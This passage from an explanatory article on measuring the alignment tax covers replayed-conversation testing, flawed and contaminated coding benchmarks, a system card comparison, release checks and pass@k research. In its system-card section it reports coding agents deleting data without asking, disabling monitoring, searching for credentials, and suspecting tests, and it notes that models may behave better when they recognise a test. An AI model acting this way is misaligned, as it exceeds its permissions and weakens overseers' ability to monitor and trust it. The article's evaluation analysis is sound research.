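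This suggests that anyone checking for regressions should replay the same conversations with both the old and new versions and compare the replies. The comparison cancels simulation errors that affect both versions equally. It also removes the effect of changes in traffic, which can be large. The researchers found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may account for some of that.

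The old model also shapes the prompts. Each conversation includes its earlier replies, and if the new version is the first that can edit spreadsheets, last month's conversations will contain few requests to do so. The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a person would have responded or where the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary, and emotional reliance seems like a problem that might take many turns to develop.

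Tools create another difficulty, because a coding assistant may call hundreds of them in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. The files have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. To test how realistic the simulations were, it had a judge model compare pairs of real and simulated runs and pick the real one. The judge initially picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

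Rare failures need very large samples. If a failure occurs in a share $q$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $N$ contains no example is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures that occur in roughly one in 200,000 replies or more often. A sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of missing a failure at that rate, and a sample of a million has a 90% chance of missing one that occurs once in ten million. With hundreds of millions of users, a failure that rare could happen every day, so OpenAI continues to use prompts designed to provoke the most serious failures.

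OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details before the tests, and it reports only totals. Automatic removal can't be perfect, since a detailed story about a small workplace may identify someone without naming anyone. The other people in the story also never agreed to the use of the conversation.

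Because of privacy rules and technical limits, Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. Without attached documents in the sample, an alignment tax like the 2022 PPO model's loss in reading comprehension would be easy to miss.

One advantage of replayed conversations over written tests is that models seldom recognize them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the live ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For the traditional evaluations, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the figure was at least 98.9%. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, those evaluations would overstate how well it behaves in normal use.

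### Why fixed benchmarks need repair

A benchmark stays the same while the models and the web around it change. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, was for a while the standard test of programming ability. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. OpenAI selected the 500 problems by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

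The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26 cases the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three bugs.

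The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which were ones a strong model found hard. But the 82 flawed problems the audit found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

Some models did have prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. Its training data had apparently included information about when the project introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some official solutions or problem descriptions, which indicates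 that this material was in their training data.

Both faults affect a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning. If both versions fail the 82 flawed problems, a true loss of 5 points on the other 418 appears as a loss of 4.2 points over all 500. Memorized solutions can distort the comparison more. Fine-tuning might make a model forget a few of them, which would look like a loss of programming skill, or the newer version might have seen more of them, which could hide a real loss.

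OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken as well. Anyone who relies on a fixed benchmark should therefore expect to keep checking it, starting with the items that every version of the model fails. Some new items should also stay private so that they can't end up in training data.

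### What a system card reveals about the tax

Companies publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mostly compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier release, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes both public benchmark scores and results on real conversations. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

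On HealthBench, a public test of answers to medical questions, longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Before adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, which was 2.8 points below the 58.4 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but Sol's answers were about a quarter shorter. After adjustment, Sol scored 57.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. Astra scored 58.3. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly.

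The card also reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These real conversations are a poor sample for comparing versions because users flagged them when earlier models made errors. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. Among the conversations where the old model erred, the new one errs in only 10%, so it looks far better even though it is exactly as good. If Sol shares more weaknesses with earlier models than Astra does, this effect could explain some of Astra's lead.

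A replay of unselected tasks largely avoids the problem. OpenAI gave both models the same 54,218 tasks, which its employees had previously given to coding agents, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. If the flags were independent, the difference would be almost four standard errors. Flags for minor misbehaviour were also less common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol, but Astra searched for credentials more often.

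This simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge picked Astra's simulated run over the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

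None of these comparisons measures the alignment tax, because Astra differs from Sol in its pre-training data as well as its fine-tuning. To measure it, an outsider would need scores for Astra's own base model, like those OpenAI published for GPT-4's base model in 2023. The card's table on workplace tasks does list a "Base Model", but this is the finished model without an extra set of instructions about when to ask for confirmation.

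Outsiders can do some of this testing. When a company releases the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned one, anyone can run benchmarks on both and compare the scores. When a model is available only as a service, outsiders can replay public conversations with the old and new versions. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave in live use were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic.

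### A worked release check

Suppose a company wants to replace its assistant with a newly fine-tuned version. Before running any tests, it writes down the task groups, the grading instructions and the largest decline it will accept in each group. The limits depend on how much harm a failure would do. The limit for writing can be loose because a slightly duller story does little harm, but the limit for flattery in personal advice should be strict. If the company sets the limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever decline it finds.

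The company then runs both versions on two fixed benchmarks and on a fresh sample of conversations from the past few weeks, with no more than one conversation per user so that the items are close to independent. Translation makes up only 3% of its traffic, and a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about 300 translations, so the company samples extra ones and counts translation as 3% when it calculates an overall average. Both versions reply to every conversation in the same simulated environment. The graders don't know which version wrote which reply, and people check some of the grades by hand.

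Each reply either passes or fails. If the new version fails $b$ items that the old one passed and passes $c$ items that the old one failed, out of $n$ items, the change and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

This is the paired comparison for pass-or-fail scores. A group passes if the whole 95% interval, $d \pm 1.96\,SE$, lies above the limit, and it fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is undecided. The results below are invented. Changes and limits are in percentage points.

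| Task group | Items | Lost | Gained | Change (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: reading | 5,000 | 140 | 110 | −0.6 (−1.2 to 0.0) | −1.5 | Pass |
| Benchmark: code | 500 | 20 | 15 | −1.0 (−3.3 to 1.3) | −2.0 | Undecided |
| Traffic: writing | 2,000 | 120 | 180 | +3.0 (1.3 to 4.7) | −2.0 | Pass |
| Traffic: questions about a document | 4,000 | 120 | 100 | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.2) | −1.5 | Pass |
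| Traffic: translation | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | −6.0 (−7.9 to −4.1) | −2.0 | Fail |
| Traffic: personal advice without flattery | 3,000 | 60 | 15 | −1.5 (−2.1 to −0.9) | −0.5 | Fail |

If writing makes up 60% of the traffic, document questions 25%, personal advice 12% and translation 3%, the average pass rate on real conversations rises by 1.3 points. But under its own limits, the company must still fix translation and personal advice before release, perhaps by averaging the new version's weights with the old version's or by changing the rewards.

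The code result is undecided because the benchmark is too small. At the same rates of loss and gain, the company would need about 2,700 problems to show that the loss is within the limit. It can add coding tasks from its own traffic, but it should decide the size of the second sample before collecting it. If it keeps adding tasks until the version passes, it will eventually approve a bad version by chance.

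Requiring every group to pass makes the check cautious. A version whose true loss in some group is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing that group, and testing more groups can't increase the chance that it passes them all. But a good version is also more likely to be delayed, because an inconclusive result in any one group is enough to hold it up.

Once the repaired version passes, the company can run an A/B test with a small share of users. It should apply the same graders to those conversations and not rely on thumbs-ups alone. After release, it grades live traffic again and compares the rates with its forecasts to learn how far to trust the replay next time.

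Small losses can still build up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If each of five updates lost 1 point on reading, all five might pass a limit of 1.5 points per update, but the model would end up 5 points worse. A company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older release and limit the total loss. If it has the base model, it should run that on the benchmarks too, with worked examples in the prompt, to measure the alignment tax.

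## 2023 to 2026: what a single-attempt score leaves out

A benchmark usually gives a model one try at each question, and a replay test usually grades one reply to each request. These scores don't measure how much the model's answers would vary over repeated attempts. Fine-tuning can improve the first answer while making repeated answers less varied. A person who wants ten story ideas, or a program that tries a hundred fixes for a bug, may then get less from the new version even though its score has risen.

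### Less variety after RLHF

Output diversity is how much a model's answers vary, either for one prompt or across many. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* cites a well-known complaint that ChatGPT can hardly produce more than a handful of jokes.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured what RLHF contributes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, using PPO. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, the RLHF model did better than the SFT model on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which neither had been fine-tuned on. In a separate test of instruction-following models, both models' answers got worse on requests with several steps, but the RLHF model's declined much less.

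To measure variety, the researchers had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They compared the 16 by wording, by meaning (using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers), and by how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, but the rate of contradictions did not differ meaningfully. This loss of variety is mild for summarization, because summaries of one post should agree about what happened and few people need the same facts phrased 16 ways. It would be worse in fiction, where Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice.

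The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. The result also covers only summaries. Early tests on the instruction-following models found no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures were designed for outputs about one sentence long.

A stronger KL penalty further reduced the variety of the summaries and lowered their quality, even though it should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists low variety alongside the loss of calibration that GPT-4 showed after post-training.

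### Counting successes over several attempts

For tasks with a right answer, the usual measure of range is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Testers don't know $p$. They make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ of those attempts would contain at least one success:

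$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible selections of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. Putting $p = 2/10$ into the simpler formula gives 0.67. Over many repetitions of the test, the simpler formula's average estimate is too low, while the counting formula's is correct. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean over its tasks.

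Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. A base model solves each with probability 0.2 on any attempt. Its fine-tuned version always solves six and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per task | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The tuned model scores three times as high with one attempt, but it trails from five attempts on because retries never help it. A different tuned model that solves each task 60% of the time would have the same single-attempt score but reach 0.99 at five attempts. A single-attempt score of 0.60 therefore doesn't show whether a model is unable to solve four of the tasks or would solve them on a retry.

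### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA base models with versions that other researchers had trained this way.

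With one attempt, the trained models were ahead, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Both models received the same prompt without worked examples, which put the base model at a disadvantage. Its answers were often badly formatted or nonsensical, but enough were usable for it to come out ahead.

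The researchers also followed a model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

The trained model's less random output explains some of the loss. Raising its sampling temperature, which gives less probable tokens a better chance of being chosen, made its output as random as the base model's. Its results over many attempts then improved slightly but still trailed the base model's. Adding a light KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

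The coding experiments were slightly different because they started with models that had already been fine-tuned and could follow instructions. The results show that reinforcement learning narrowed these models, but they don't compare them with the original base models.

Lucky guesses are a concern in mathematics, where the program checks only the final answer. Answers in AIME, the American competition behind the AIME24 benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out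 one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing therefore can't explain most of these successes, though the AIME24 check covers very few problems.

They conclude that current reinforcement learning of this kind helps a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, was an exception. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation models trained on ChatGPT's answers had learned mostly style, but DeepSeek-R1's solutions include the long working that leads to the answer.

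### Fourteen pairs of models with tools

A base model has seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, which may be why it can find solutions by chance. It has seen much less text in which an assistant calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, so if post-training creates any new ability, it should be this kind of tool use. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 14 pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a base model and its developer's post-trained version. The pairs come from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and range from 3 to 35 billion parameters.

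The researchers gave every model 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks:

- BFCL (200 tasks) has the model call functions over several turns. A program then compares the state it has produced with the correct one.
- WebShop (500 tasks) gives the model a shopping instruction and a simulated store with 1,000 products. Only a purchase that matches the instruction completely counts as a success.
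- ACEBench (770 tasks) consists mostly of choosing tools and filling in their inputs. Only 20 of its tasks are longer interactions.

The clearest example is gemma-4-31B on WebShop. With one attempt, the base model solved about 18% of the tasks and the post-trained model about 40%. The base model caught up after roughly three attempts. At 128 attempts, it had solved 87.6% and the post-trained model 56.0%. In alignment-tax terms, post-training raised the score by about 22 points at one attempt and lowered it by about 32 at 128.

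| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training moved most tasks out of the middle row to one extreme or the other. Of the 500 tasks, the base model solved 165 that the post-trained model never solved, and the post-trained model solved 7 that the base model never solved.

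Small models showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the largest base model in each family overtook its post-trained version at about 22 attempts, but the smallest never did. Small base models often fail to write tool calls in the right format, and by fixing this, post-training lets them solve tasks they never solved before. Large base models need this fix less and have more solutions to lose. The loss of coverage therefore grew with model size, contrary to the claim that larger models avoid such losses.

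### What the sharpening tax measures

Oh and colleagues condense each comparison into one number, the sharpening tax. For a budget of $K$ attempts, they first calculate how much a model gains from retries, written here as $V(K)$, and then subtract the post-trained model's value from the base model's:

$$V(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m}{1-\text{pass@}1}, \qquad \text{Tax}(K) = V_{\text{base}}(K) - V_{\text{post}}(K)$$

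Here $m$ is the average of the model's scores with 1 to $K-1$ attempts, so the numerator is the final score minus that average. Dividing by $1-\text{pass@}1$ adjusts for how often the first attempt fails, and $V$ always lies between 0 and 1. In the ten-task example with $K = 5$, the base model's final score is 0.67 and its scores with one to four attempts average 0.41. The difference is 0.26, which divided by 0.8 gives a $V$ of 0.33. The tuned model gains nothing from retries, so its $V$ is 0 and the tax is 0.33.

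At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark, but the base model solved more tasks than the post-trained model in only 26. A positive tax therefore doesn't always mean that post-training reduced the number of tasks a model could solve. The 95% interval for the difference in tasks solved excludes zero in 18 of the 26 cases where the base model was ahead, and in 13 of the cases where the post-trained model was ahead.

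The figures differ because $V$ depends on how long a model takes to succeed as well as on whether it does. Of two models with the same pass@1 and the same pass@128, the one that needs more retries has the higher $V$. This can make the tax misleading. On WebShop, the smallest Gemma pair has a tax of 0.081, even though the post-trained version led at every number of attempts and finished at 65.2%, compared with 48.6% for the base model. gemma-4-31B lost the ability to solve a third of the tasks, but its tax is only 0.036 because its base model found most of its solutions early. Comparing pass@k directly is a better way to tell whether fine-tuning has put tasks out of reach.

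Estimating the tax takes relatively few attempts. Estimates from 8 attempts on half of the tasks ranked the 42 combinations in much the same order as estimates from 32 attempts on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

### Did the set-up favour the base models?

A base model has no built-in format for conversations or tool calls, so Oh and colleagues gave each one a harness, a small program that connects the model to the tools. The harness lists the tools as Python functions, includes instructions for writing a call, and stops the model before it generates the tool's reply itself, but it contains no examples of solved tasks. The post-trained models ran without the harness, in the format their developers intended.

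The researchers justify the difference by testing eight of the pairs both ways. The table gives the average share of tasks solved within 32 attempts.

| Benchmark | Base, chat format | Base, harness | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 15.2% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 37.1% |
| WebShop | 39.5% | 49.2% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| ACEBench | 89.2% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 84.4% |

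The harness hurt the post-trained models on average, so it was fair to test them without it. But the base models needed it on BFCL, where six of the eight scored zero without it. For gemma-4-31B on WebShop, the harness determined whether the base or post-trained model solved more tasks. Within 32 attempts, the base model solved 78.4% of tasks with the harness and 38.8% without it, while the post-trained model solved 52.0% in its usual format and 54.4% with the harness. The base model could therefore solve more of the tasks, but someone who ran it in the chat format would have seen no advantage. The designers also adjusted the harness to suit what base models read and wrote best in trials, and they gave the post-trained models no comparable attention.

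The researchers turned off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, for every post-trained model that has it. They wanted to treat all the families alike, and because they counted attempts, not tokens, a long chain of reasoning would have added computation without raising the count. But many people use these models with thinking mode on, and one purpose of post-training is to teach models to reason at length. When the researchers turned thinking mode on for two large models on BFCL, both improved, but the base models still caught up with enough attempts and the tax didn't become negative. Two models on one benchmark are too few to settle how thinking mode affects the other pairs.

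Lucky successes are harder to rule out than the paper suggests. It argues that flawed work can't earn credit through a lucky final answer because these benchmarks check what the model did. That is convincing for BFCL, where a random series of function calls would almost never produce the right state, but less so for WebShop. If a search narrowed the choice to ten products and the model picked one at random each time, it would be right a tenth of the time and almost certain to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. A model that always chose the same wrong product would never succeed, although its judgment might be no worse. Reading a sample of the rare successes, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics, would help show how many came from skill.

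The developers of these models haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training caused the narrowing. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two simple games: Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice. They tested the model on 64 new tasks from each game before and after this training, and coverage at 128 attempts fell by 22 points on Sokoban and 15 on FrozenLake.

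### When extra attempts are worth having

Most people take the first answer a model gives them, and for them the post-trained models are clearly better. Someone who lets an assistant do their shopping wants the right purchase every time, and can't use 128 purchases if only one is correct. So although the base models gained most from retries on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, it is a poor example of a task for which anyone would want a base model.

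Oh and colleagues reply that coverage matters when one good solution is enough and can be identified automatically. A programmer can run tests on a hundred candidate fixes and keep one that passes, and a proof checker can do the same for formal mathematics. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is useful for such work, unlike one that never succeeds. This argument depends on how reliable the checker is. If the tests miss some errors, making more attempts also increases the chance that a wrong solution will pass.

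With a good checker, a developer can use both models. In the ten-task example, the tuned model solves six tasks with one attempt at each. Giving the base model up to ten attempts at each of the other four raises the expected total to 9.6, using at most 50 attempts. The base model alone, with up to ten attempts per task, solves 8.9 on average and may need 100 attempts. The researchers' own version used 32 trial attempts with each model to decide which one should handle a task. For the largest models on WebShop, this raised the share of tasks solved within 128 attempts by 13.6 percentage points over the post-trained models alone.

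Training can also preserve some of the range. A higher temperature when the model is in use often recovers some coverage, but it didn't improve pass@1 for any of the four large models tested, and sometimes lowered it clearly. Oh and colleagues instead varied the temperature during reinforcement learning, according to how often the model had recently solved each task. In the simplest case, the rule is

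$$T = \tau^{\,1-2\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated success rate and $\tau$ sets the range. With $\tau = 1.5$, the model practises a task it always fails at a temperature of 1.5, which produces more unusual attempts, and a task it always solves at 0.67. The table compares this with ordinary PPO on the two games, averaged over five training runs.

| | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 attempt | FrozenLake, 128 attempts |
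|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO with varying temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

The new method did better in every column, but training runs varied a lot. On Sokoban, its 15-point advantage at 128 attempts is about as large as the combined 95% margin of error of the two averages. On FrozenLake, its 6-point advantage is about half the combined margin. Even with the varying temperature, both models solved fewer tasks in 128 attempts than the model they started from.
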